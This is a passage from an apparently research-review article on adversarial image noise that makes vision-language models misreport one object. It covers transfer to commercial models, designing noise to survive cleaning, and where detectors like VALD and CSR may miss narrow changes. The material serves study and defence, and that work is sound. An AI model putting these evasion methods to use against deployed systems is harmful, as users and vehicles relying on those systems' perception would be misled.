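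Zhang and colleagues used one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge every answer and didn't check its judgements against human ones. Their strict test also doesn't measure preservation, because their attack isn't meant to preserve anything. But the study's separate conversations and intermediate outcomes would be just as useful for evaluating a fine-grained attack.

### A better test

A better test could start with several unrelated questions per image, chosen before the attack and graded by their distance from the target. Two questions at each of four distances would give eight. For the photograph of the brown house, with its colour as the target, they might include these:

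| Distance from the target | Example |
|---|---|
| Same object, another property | How many windows does the house have? |
| Close to the target | What is on the ground in front of the house? |
| Another object | What is the boy wearing? |
| Whole scene | What season does the picture show? |

To check the rest of the image, the evaluator should ask mostly open questions and report results for any yes/no questions separately. The evaluator should leave out questions whose correct answer follows from the target.

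Let $a_i$ be the model's answer to the target question, $\hat a_i$ the attacker's false answer, $b_{ij}$ its answer to unrelated question $j$ and $c_{ij}$ the correct one. With $m$ unrelated questions, joint success is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a_i]\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[b_{ij} = c_{ij}].$$

An image counts as a success only if the model gives the intended answer about the target and answers every unrelated question correctly. Because one wrong answer in eight makes an image fail, it would help to report the number of errors per image as well. Accuracy at each distance from the target would show whether the errors stay near it or spread across the image. Free-form descriptions would still be needed to catch invented objects that the questions don't cover.

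The model should then answer the same questions under several other conditions. Asking slightly reworded questions about the clean image measures the model's ordinary inconsistency. Adding random noise with the same budget measures the effect of untargeted noise. Running the attack without its protective term shows how much of the rest is preserved without it. Finally, visibly editing the picture to make the house red shows which other answers should change.

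These baselines affect how we read $J$. If only 80% of clean images get all eight answers right on a second attempt, an attack that gets 60% does better than that figure suggests. If random noise already reduces the share to 65%, much of the attack's loss comes from adding any noise, whatever the attack targets.

Attacks should be compared at equal ASR, because weak attacks preserve more. In Cao and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, a purification filter raised MF-ii's CleanACC from 72% to 92% but cut its ASR from 64% to 5%. CleanACC rose because the filter had removed most of the attack's effect, not because the attack had become more precise.

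Running each attack at several strengths would give a curve of preservation against attack success rate. We could then compare two attacks at the strengths where each produces the false answer for, say, 60% of images. Error bars should be calculated over images rather than individual answers, since eight answers about one attacked image all depend on the same noise.

If a language model judges the answers, people should check a random sample of them without knowing which attack or baseline produced each answer. If they disagree with the model on 5% of 200 answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem but not a subtle one. The sample should include every condition, because a model may judge ordinary clean answers well but misjudge the odd, blended descriptions that attacks produce.

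## Do these attacks carry over to other architectures and to commercial models?

A transfer result is more impressive when the attacker knew less about the victim model. On open models, Cao and colleagues' IPGA-R and the attacks in *ADVEDM* are gray-box, because they use the victim's image encoder. Nie and colleagues' V-Attack is much closer to a real black-box attack, because they usually compute it on three CLIP encoders at once, none of which is LLaVA's.

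The high success rates of IPGA-R and *ADVEDM* on open models show that the noise can still work when the projector and language model change, but we can't tell from these results whether it can also work when the encoder changes.

### What a shared encoder gives the attacker

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, say that for an attack to transfer, the noise must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must pass through the projector and language model and alter the answer. If the surrogate is the victim's own encoder, the attacker has met the first condition before sending the image.

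A rough calculation shows what the attacker loses with a different encoder. Suppose the attacker wants to raise some score inside the victim, such as the match with "red". Let $g_V$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels and $g_S$ the corresponding gradient on the surrogate. The attacker only knows $g_S$, so a single step at the full budget sets each pixel's noise to $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})$. For small noise, the victim's score changes by about

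$$\sum_i g_{V,i}\,\delta_i = (2p-1)\,\epsilon\,\|g_V\|_1,$$

where $\|g_V\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the victim's gradient and $p$ is the share of that total at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. With a shared encoder, $p$ can be close to 1 and the attack gets nearly the full effect. At $p = 0.55$ it gets a tenth of it, and at $p = 0.5$ it gets nothing.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* directly tests whether an attack transfers between encoders by applying noise generated with four different encoders to the same victim model, LLaVA. The attack, GDA, is untargeted, so any wrong description counts as a success.

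| Surrogate encoder | GDA's success on LLaVA |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (the type LLaVA uses) | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% |

Even the last figure may overstate how well the attack works. A judge model counts the attack as successful when LLaVA's caption of the altered image doesn't fit the clean photograph, but the paper doesn't report how often LLaVA's captions of clean photographs fail the same check.

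V-Attack shows the same dependence for a targeted change to one object. These are its average caption scores, out of 1, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | LLaVA | InternVL | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own encoder | 0.530 | 0.187 | 0.174 |
| Three other CLIP encoders | 0.352 | 0.315 | 0.292 |

When the attack uses three other encoders instead of LLaVA's, its score falls by a third on LLaVA and rises by about two thirds on the other two models. Noise that works on several encoders is more likely to rely on something that also affects a fourth.

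An attack built on a single surrogate model can transfer better if it alters features in more of the surrogate's layers. When Nie and colleagues attacked the value features of the last four layers instead of only the last layer, the caption score on InternVL rose from 0.283 to 0.465 on COCO photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The score on DeepSeek-VL, which combines different kinds of encoder, rose less, from 0.210 to 0.325.

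Changing the encoder can disrupt a fine-grained attack more than a global one. A fine-grained attack works only if its side effects on the rest of the image cancel out, and the attacker can arrange this only on the surrogate model. On another encoder, the intended effect shrinks and the side effects may reappear.

Attacks that aren't limited to the encoder can also transfer poorly. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) presents a targeted attack that requires full access to the model and is designed to keep working when the user changes the question. The attack transferred poorly to other models, as did all the older attacks in the comparison. The paper suggests this is because models differ too much in their encoders, projectors, language models and attention patterns.

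### Models draw on different parts of the picture

A more specific explanation for poor transfer, from *Grounding-Driven Attack*, is that models rely on different regions of the same image. Zhang and colleagues marked the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and measured how much the selections overlapped. The table converts their averages into the approximate share of patches that two selections have in common. Two random selections would share 20%.

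| Maps compared | Top patches in common |
|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27% |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 17% |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20% |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20% |
| LLaVA and a text-guided map | 36% |

Surprisingly, the attention maps in the third row, from LLaVA's language model and LLaVA's own type of encoder, agree no more than chance would predict, yet that encoder was by far the best surrogate for attacking LLaVA. So a mismatch between attention maps can't be the main reason that attacks fail to transfer. Noise computed on a shared encoder changes the features the language model receives, regardless of where the encoder's attention falls.

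The mismatch matters more for an attack that uses the surrogate's attention to choose where to add noise, because it may put much of that noise on patches that the victim barely uses. The text-guided map in the last row is a better guide. It marks the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between the image and a caption of it, and GDA concentrates its noise there. Doing this instead of spreading the noise evenly raised success from 48.8% to 55.4% on LLaVA, from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4% to 41.2% on InternVL3.

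However, part of that gain may come from stronger noise. GDA fixes only the average budget at 8/255, so pixels in the marked regions can change by more than 8 levels while background pixels change by less.

*ADVEDM*'s removal attack and V-Attack also use text to choose their patches, which should help them transfer. But the text-guided map still misses nearly two thirds of LLaVA's most important patches, and a fine-grained attack has to find the patches for one object rather than for the whole caption.

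### Is a Q-Former easier to attack than an MLP?

Changing the projector is a separate problem from changing the encoder. Zhang and colleagues studied compressed projectors. They compared noise that pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value with noise that does the same to the projector's output. They used 2,000 questions about photographs and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows the models' scores under the white-box attack CW.

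| Victim | Clean | Encoder attacked | Projector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 71.9 | 41.5 | 11.5 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 72.4 | 41.0 | 15.9 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 68.2 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 75.5 | 43.6 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-13B | 78.6 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 77.3 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, pooled to 36 vectors | 73.1 | 62.0 | 64.1 |

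Attacking InstructBLIP's Q-Former does more damage than attacking its encoder in all four versions. Attacking LLaVA's MLP does slightly less damage than attacking its encoder. The two models have different encoders, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the last two columns can be compared within a row.

The last row shows a test of whether the Q-Former is weak because it has so few outputs. Averaging neighbouring patches reduced LLaVA's 576 vectors to 36, close to the Q-Former's 32, and attacking the projector still gave the attacker no advantage, so something else in the Q-Former's design must be the cause. Noise may be able to change which patches a learned query draws on, whereas pooling always gives each patch the same weight, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

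The fall to 11.5 is the extreme case. With Vicuna as the language model, attacking the Q-Former lowers the score by only 3 to 6 points more than attacking the encoder does. CW also penalises large noise instead of setting a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so the attacks on the encoder and the Q-Former may have used different amounts of noise. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the XXL version scored 43.6 after an attack on the encoder and 31.0 after one on the Q-Former, a much smaller gap than with CW.

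Most of the advantage also disappears when the attacker doesn't have the victim's exact Q-Former. With the CW attack on the XXL version, noise computed on the Q-Former of InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B lowered the score to 35.4. Noise from a Q-Former that Zhang and colleagues trained lowered it to 39.9, barely below the 41.5 from attacking the encoder alone. Computing the noise on three such Q-Formers together worked somewhat better than using one.

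IPGA-R is in a similar position because its Q-Former isn't the victim's finished one. The large white-box drops are therefore weak evidence of how much IPGA-R can gain by attacking through the projector.

All of these projector attacks are untargeted. A score of 11.5 means most answers are wrong, but the attacker neither chose the wrong answers nor tried to preserve the right ones. Attacks that easily disrupt a projector don't necessarily make it easy to steer the model toward a chosen answer. IPGA-R, for instance, succeeded about as often on LLaVA as on MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former.

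### Results on commercial models

Commercial models are the hardest test because the attacker doesn't know their encoder, projector or image processing. All three fine-grained studies include some.

| Attack | Budget and sample | Results | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGA-R | 8/255, 500 images | GPT-4: 16.6%; Gemini 2.5: 8.2% | The model gives the chosen false answer to one question |
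| *ADVEDM*, removal | 16/255, 100 images | GPT-4o: 58%; Gemini 2.0: 55%; Claude 3.5: 60% | The target object is missing from the description |
| V-Attack | 16/255, 300 images | GPT-5: 0.534; Gemini 2.5: 0.453; Claude 4: 0.263 | Average caption score, with half points |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks. The second and third attacks had twice the perturbation budget of the first, and both used several surrogates. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because many things can cause a model to leave an object out of a description, but few can cause it to call a coat blue when it isn't.

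V-Attack's figures are even harder to interpret because its scoring includes half points. A score of 0.534 on GPT-5 could mean full success on anywhere from 7% to 53% of the images.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. On GPT-4, IPGA-R produced the false answer for 83 of 500 images, compared with 52 for MF-it, the best of the older attacks. That lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. On Gemini 2.5, the lead was much less convincing, at 41 to 31, and plain IPGA did better than IPGA-R, with 53.

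### One surrogate or several?

IPGA-R did much worse on commercial models than on the open models, where it succeeded on 52% to 86% of images. But V-Attack did better on GPT-4o (0.668 on captions) than on any of the three open models in the same test, so IPGA-R's drop doesn't show that commercial models are more robust in general.

GDA's results suggest that the choice of surrogates explains much of the difference. With a single CLIP encoder and a budget of 8/255, GDA succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0. Doubling the budget raised these rates to at most about 20%. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the image during the attack, the rates rose to 80.0% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for Gemini 2.0, apparently at the original budget.

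GDA only has to make the description wrong, so we shouldn't expect an equally large gain for a targeted attack. Still, IPGA-R's weak results may be due more to its surrogate than to its use of query outputs. Cao and colleagues don't say which encoder they used for the commercial tests, where they couldn't have used the victim model's own encoder. Adding surrogates would take more work for IPGA-R than for V-Attack, because each encoder needs a Q-Former trained on its features.

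For its commercial tests, *ADVEDM* switched to several surrogates (three CLIP encoders and a SigLIP encoder) and used an optimisation method designed for transfer. Removing an object succeeded in 57.7% of cases on average, about 19 percentage points less than in the gray-box tests. For adding an object, the paper reports a drop of about 30%. If that means percentage points, roughly 40% of those attacks succeeded.

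### Did the rest of the image survive?

On the commercial models, IPGA-R preserved the answer to the unrelated question for about 93% of images, which is higher than on open models. The older attacks also scored between 90% and 93%, probably because most of the attacks failed.

As with the open models, the published totals give only a range for how many attacks changed the target answer and preserved the unrelated one. On GPT-4, IPGA-R changed the target answer in 83 images and spoiled the unrelated answer in 34. It therefore did both in between 49 and 83 images. On Gemini 2.5 the range is 4 to 41, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacks that changed the target answer could have preserved the unrelated one.

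Individual examples show that an attack can change one object in a model's description and preserve the rest. In one, GPT-4 misidentified a cat watching a laptop as a dog, but still recognized the laptop and described its keyboard and hinges.

*ADVEDM* provides stronger evidence because it compares whole descriptions. On the three commercial models, an average of 70.0% of the described objects remained after the removal attack. The average object therefore disappeared 30% of the time, while the target disappeared 57.7% of the time. That gap is about 28 points, compared with about 43 in the gray-box tests on open models. The attack is still selective on models it was developed without access to, but less so, as we would expect if some of the cancellation fails on a new encoder.

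That comparison is rough because the budgets, images and victim models all changed. With only 100 images, the differences between GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance. A global attack with the same four surrogates would have shown how much of the selectivity comes from the fine-grained method, but *ADVEDM* doesn't report one.

### Newer models

AI companies have since released successors to all the commercial models in these fine-grained tests, and none of the three studies includes a model from 2026. Their results show no simple trend with release date. V-Attack's caption score fell from 0.668 on GPT-4o to 0.534 on GPT-5, but Claude 4, released a few months before GPT-5, was much more resistant than either.

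Reasoning before answering gave little protection. V-Attack scored 0.453 on captions from Gemini 2.5 and 0.472 when the model reasoned first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one example, OpenAI's o3 identified a dog as a cat after generating a plan to identify the animal by its biological characteristics and spending 12 seconds on the picture.

Newer models remain vulnerable to noise computed on other encoders, at least when the attacker doesn't need to preserve the rest of the scene. GDA made GPT-5.4 misdescribe 81.7% of images, a slightly higher share than for GPT-4o, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Astra in most cases. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows selected answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their ordinary web interfaces. All three described a photograph of a panda as a dog, the subject of the attackers' target picture.

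## Which defences work against such a narrow manipulation?

The easiest defence is to clean every image before it reaches the model, because the operator doesn't have to retrain the model or work out which images are suspicious. But cleaning can also remove small details, which fine-grained attacks often target.

### Four ways to clean an image

Cao and colleagues tested IPGA-R against four cleaners. The simplest, bit-depth reduction, rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, which removes part of the noise and amplifies the rest. With 4 bits instead of 8, for example, the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, so a value of 120 rounds to 119. If the noise has lowered that value to 112, it still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. If the noise has raised it to 128, it rounds to 136, and the change grows from 8 to 17.

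JPEG compression splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and stores the rapidly varying ones coarsely. This tends to remove noise that changes from one pixel to the next. The third cleaner, the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), is a network trained to remove adversarial noise.

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into pictures step by step. It first mixes the attacked image $x'$ with random noise $z$ and then has the generator remove the noise:

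$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can shift a value by at most 0.063. At $a = 0.9$, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much, so it masks most of the attacker's pattern. It can also mask small details of the photograph, which the generator then replaces with plausible ones.

The table gives IPGA-R's ASR first and CleanACC second, in percent.

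| Victim | No cleaning | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.3 / 85.2 | 81.9 / 86.2 | 22.2 / 65.1 | 15.8 / 92.6 | 6.9 / 91.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8 / 86.0 | 84.0 / 89.0 | 21.0 / 93.5 | 16.5 / 94.5 | 6.1 / 91.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9 / 74.2 | 64.4 / 75.1 | 17.9 / 68.6 | 14.9 / 77.0 | 10.4 / 75.5 |
| LLaVA | 65.4 / 76.7 | 54.2 / 78.4 | 13.7 / 83.4 | 10.0 / 82.4 | 5.8 / 81.2 |
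| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.4 / 83.4 | 40.4 / 85.6 | 9.7 / 90.4 | 8.7 / 89.0 | 6.6 / 89.4 |

Bit-depth reduction hardly helps. JPEG compression, which almost any system could apply, stops about three quarters or more of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and DiffPure stops the most on every model.

Cleaning the images lowers accuracy on unrelated questions, though it's hard to tell by how much. Every model answered all of these questions correctly on the original photographs, but BLIP-2 gets only 65% right under JPEG. The attack is unlikely to be the cause, because BLIP-2's accuracy on these questions (CleanACC) is also about 64% under JPEG after MF-ii and Chain of Attack. But InstructBLIP, which has the same type of image encoder, gets 94% under JPEG, and Cao and colleagues don't explain the gap. Under DiffPure, BLIP-2 still gets about 9% of the questions wrong.

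The last few percent of ASR are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often a model gives the attacker's answer about an unattacked image after cleaning. After DiffPure cleaned IPGA-R's images, BLIP-2 gave the false answer for 73 of 1,065. It also got 91 of the unrelated questions wrong, so it probably misread some targets because the picture had changed. On a yes/no target question, any such mistake counts as a success for the attacker. MF-ii and Chain of Attack provide a rough baseline, with 48 and 46 false answers, so about 25 of IPGA-R's 73 are probably due to the attack surviving.

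### When the attacker plans for the cleaning

Cao and colleagues call these tests "defense-aware", but they computed the noise without any of the cleaners in the loop. An attacker who expects some cleaning step $T$ can instead look for noise that works after it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta))\big]$$

The average runs over the versions of $T$ that the defender might use, such as different crops or compression levels. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

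How well a defence works can depend heavily on how it alters the image. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) presents a defence that has a VLM caption several altered copies of an image and then combines the captions. The paper measures the result's similarity to human captions, which is 0.72 for LLaVA on clean images. M-Attack, which computes its noise on random crops, lowers this score to 0.360. The defence raises it to 0.707 when the copies are blurred, but leaves it at 0.359 when they are cropped.

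IPGA-R's results under JPEG and DiffPure are therefore closer to a best case for the defender. But a fine-grained attack would be harder to get past these defences than M-Attack, because both the false detail and the cancellation of side effects would have to survive the cleaning.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $p$ for the question and $y$ for the correct answer, the objective is

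$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, p,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the noise most damaging to the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the model answers correctly despite that noise. Training alternates between the two, so every update needs several extra attack steps. Cao and colleagues say they tested only cleaners because of this extra computation.

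Most developers train only the image encoder this way, then put it into an existing VLM. FARE (2024) keeps the new encoder's outputs close to the original CLIP's so that the language model can still use them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They compared FARE with encoders adversarially trained from the start on web-scale images and captions, training a LLaVA model around each. They measured average accuracy on four sets of questions about images, with noise of up to 8/255.

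| LLaVA's encoder | Clean images | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the VLM | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

The best model keeps more than half of its accuracy under a white-box attack that reduces the ordinary model's accuracy to zero. The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under the stronger attack was still zero.

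FARE lowered clean accuracy from 56.3% to 52.4% on questions that need outside knowledge, but from 42.9% to 31.0% on questions about text in the image. The averages do not show this larger drop, which is relevant to fine-grained attacks because questions about text often depend on small details. The web-scale encoder did much better on these questions, at 39.0%.

Malik and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which try to make the model produce a chosen caption. These succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP and in most cases against FARE at 8/255, while the web-scale encoders suppressed them. The test used only 25 images with three captions each, and the targets were whole captions. Changing one detail should require a smaller shift in the encoder's output than replacing the scene, so an encoder that resists whole-caption attacks could still allow a change to one detail. Training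 the encoder also leaves a Q-Former untrained, and Q-Formers have proved easier to disrupt than LLaVA's projector.

### Correcting the image at test time

Random noise is a surprisingly good defence for a model with an ordinary encoder. When Malik and colleagues added it to attacked images, LLaVA's scores rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. This seems to work because adversarial features are fragile. As they added more noise, the similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence held against an attacker who averaged over random noise, but not against one who had full access and adapted completely to the defence.

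The most relevant test-time defence of 2026 comes largely from the group behind V-Attack. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that CLIP's embedding of an attacked image changes sharply when they filter out fine patterns, whereas that of a clean image changes gradually. Their method, CSR, first computes

$$C = \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x'_{\text{low}})\big),$$

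where $f$ is the encoder and $x'_{\text{low}}$ is a smoothed copy of the image. If $C$ is at least 0.85, the image passes unchanged. Otherwise CSR takes three small steps that add a correction $\rho$ of at most 4/255, chosen to increase

$$\cos\big(f(x'+\rho),\, f(x'_{\text{low}})\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f(x'+\rho),\, f(x')\big).$$

The first term pulls the image toward its smoothed copy, and the second pushes it away from its attacked state. The result keeps more detail than the smoothed copy does.

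CSR is one of the few defences that have been tested on a fine-grained attack. Nie and colleagues ran V-Attack at 16/255 on 300 COCO photographs, computing the noise with the same type of encoder that LLaVA uses. CSR raised LLaVA's accuracy on the attacked images from 21.3% to 64.3% for captions and from 22.6% to 65.6% for questions. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. TTC, an earlier method of the same type, reached only 24.1% for captions and 27.3% for questions under the attack.

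So the manipulation still affects the score on about a third of the images, even though the attacker didn't design it to get around CSR. The scoring follows V-Attack's protocol, which covers only the attacked object, so it doesn't show whether the correction restored the rest of the scene or damaged it further.

CSR's other results suggest caution, because CSR was less accurate against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer, as fine-grained attacks usually do. On ImageNet, with CLIP as a classifier and noise of 4/255, CSR reached about 60% accuracy against attacks that only push the image away from its correct label. Against attacks that push it toward a chosen wrong label, accuracy was 45% to 47%, no better than FARE's.

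I also doubt that the first check would detect every narrow attack, because it compares two global embeddings. In the earlier toy example, changing one fact out of ten left a similarity of 0.90, which would pass a threshold of 0.85. Real embeddings behave less neatly, and V-Attack evidently triggered the check often enough for CSR to help. But IPGA-R explicitly limits side effects, so it might trigger the check less often.

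An attacker could also avoid fine patterns. Nie and colleagues found that noise limited to smooth patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as ordinary noise at 2/255, and left visible waves. When an attack shifted the colours of the whole picture, CSR's accuracy was only 3.7%.

Other defences from 2026 protect CLIP as a classifier, where each image has one correct label, so there is no "rest of the image" to check. *ReACT-CLIP*, by Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), adjusts the strength of the correction to each image, because defences with a fixed strength degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) uses the direction in which an attacked image's features move under various transformations, which tends to point back toward the correct class. In its tests, accuracy on corrected images could exceed accuracy on clean ones. This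 makes sense if the attack used the correct label to compute its noise, since reversing the noise then reveals that label, but an attack aimed at a false answer reveals less about the correct label.

### Why detectors may miss a small change

A detector only has to flag attacked images. VALD's detector makes ten altered copies of each image by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, and compares their embeddings with the original's. If the average similarity is too low, a VLM captions the image and the copies, and a second check measures how much the captions differ. Across three models and three attacks, the detector caught between 91% and 99.9% of attacked images.

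All three attacks aim to change the whole picture or the whole answer. Kadvil and colleagues report that the few missed images were mostly failed attacks that barely changed the caption. Their example of a weak attack with minor caption changes uses a photograph of a man in a field with two cows. In the altered caption, the man is holding an apple and there is one cow in the background. This attack would count as a success if the goal were to add an apple.

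This doesn't prove that the detector would miss a deliberate one-object attack. Such an attack can use the full noise budget, and IPGA-R's steep drop under JPEG compression suggests that the attack's false answer would often disappear in the compressed copy. The detector would then compare one caption that mentions a metal crate with another that mentions a wooden one. But captions of a clean photograph also vary by a word or two from copy to copy, so a threshold loose enough to allow this variation would probably miss the attack too.

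*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) feeds the model's caption to an image generator and compares the generated picture with the one the model saw. If the caption describes a fruit bowl and the photograph shows a street, the mismatch is obvious. If the caption says "a boy in front of a red house", the generated picture will match the photograph of the brown house in most respects. It will also differ in many ways unrelated to the attack, because the generator has to invent the boy's face, the windows and the weather. The wrong colour could easily be one of the smaller differences. Comparing an image directly with its caption has the same weakness, made worse because CLIP is poor at matching colours to objects.

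These are inferences from how the detectors work. Testing them directly would mean running IPGA-R or the attacks in *ADVEDM* against the detectors and reporting detection rates separately for attacks that changed only the target.

False alarms limit how far an operator can lower the threshold. VALD already flags 4% to 7% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, there are 40 to 70 false alarms for each attack. A false alarm in VALD mostly slows the system down, from 2 seconds per image to about 23, because it then combines the captions into a new one. The same rate would be unacceptable in a car that brakes at every alarm.

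### Checking one claim at a time

The obvious defence is to check claims about single objects instead of whole captions. *PDA* (2026) breaks a caption into separate claims about the main subject, the number of subjects, a key object, a relation and the type of scene. It then queries a VLM about each claim, given the image, and corrects the caption where the answers conflict with it. In its examples, this removes invented objects and fixes wrong counts with few other edits.

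This puts the check at the right scale, but a VLM that sees the same attacked image may repeat the mistake. V-Attack scored about as well on questions about the object as on captions, so asking again in different words offers little protection against it. Asking about a cleaned copy of the image should work better.

VALD's last stage does something similar by majority vote. It keeps the objects and attributes that most captions share and drops those that appear only once or twice, so the apple is removed if only two of eleven captions mention it. But if the noise survives in most copies, the false object stays in the final caption. Kadvil and colleagues saw this with a noisy picture of two motorcycles, where most captions mentioned a third and the final caption did too. The vote can also remove a real but minor object that most captions leave out.

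A defence that uses an independent object detector would have to check objects' labels as well as their locations. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), a captioning model still drew its boxes around the plates in an attacked photograph, but labelled each one a window on a building. Checking labels would still not catch a change of colour, because a standard detector that reports "house" doesn't report the house's colour.

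### A second model or a second sensor

A second model with a different encoder provides a more independent check. V-Attack transferred poorly when Nie and colleagues computed it on LLaVA's encoder alone, so comparing LLaVA's answers with another model's would have exposed many of the false objects. When they used three other surrogates, the attack was less successful on LLaVA but its success was more even across models, so two models are more likely to share the same error. An encoder trained on images without captions, such as DINOv2, might be a better check on CLIP than another CLIP encoder, though nobody has shown this for one-object attacks.

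The main drawback of comparing two models is false alarms on clean images. Suppose each model misreads 5% of the facts in clean images, independently of the other. They will disagree on nearly 10% of facts, and if the system checks ten facts per image, almost two thirds of clean images will trigger at least one alarm. Checking only the facts that affect a decision, such as whether the lane ahead is clear, would reduce false alarms considerably.

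In a car or a robot, a different kind of sensor could do that job. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so noise in the camera image can't change their readings. If an attack made the model overlook a truck, the lidar would still detect a large object in the lane. If the attack added a pedestrian to an empty crossing, the lidar would detect nothing there. The driving tests in *ADVEDM* use photographs of road scenes, so they don't show how many attacks such a check would catch. The value of this defence is again an inference, and it assumes that the attacker can't also alter the other sensor's data.

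The system would also need a rule for when sensors disagree. Always trusting the sensor that reports an obstacle would protect against an attack that hides a truck, but an attacker could still make the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. Distance measurements also can't verify colour or meaning. Traffic lights are among the targets in *ADVEDM*, and a lidar can confirm that a light is there but not that it is red.
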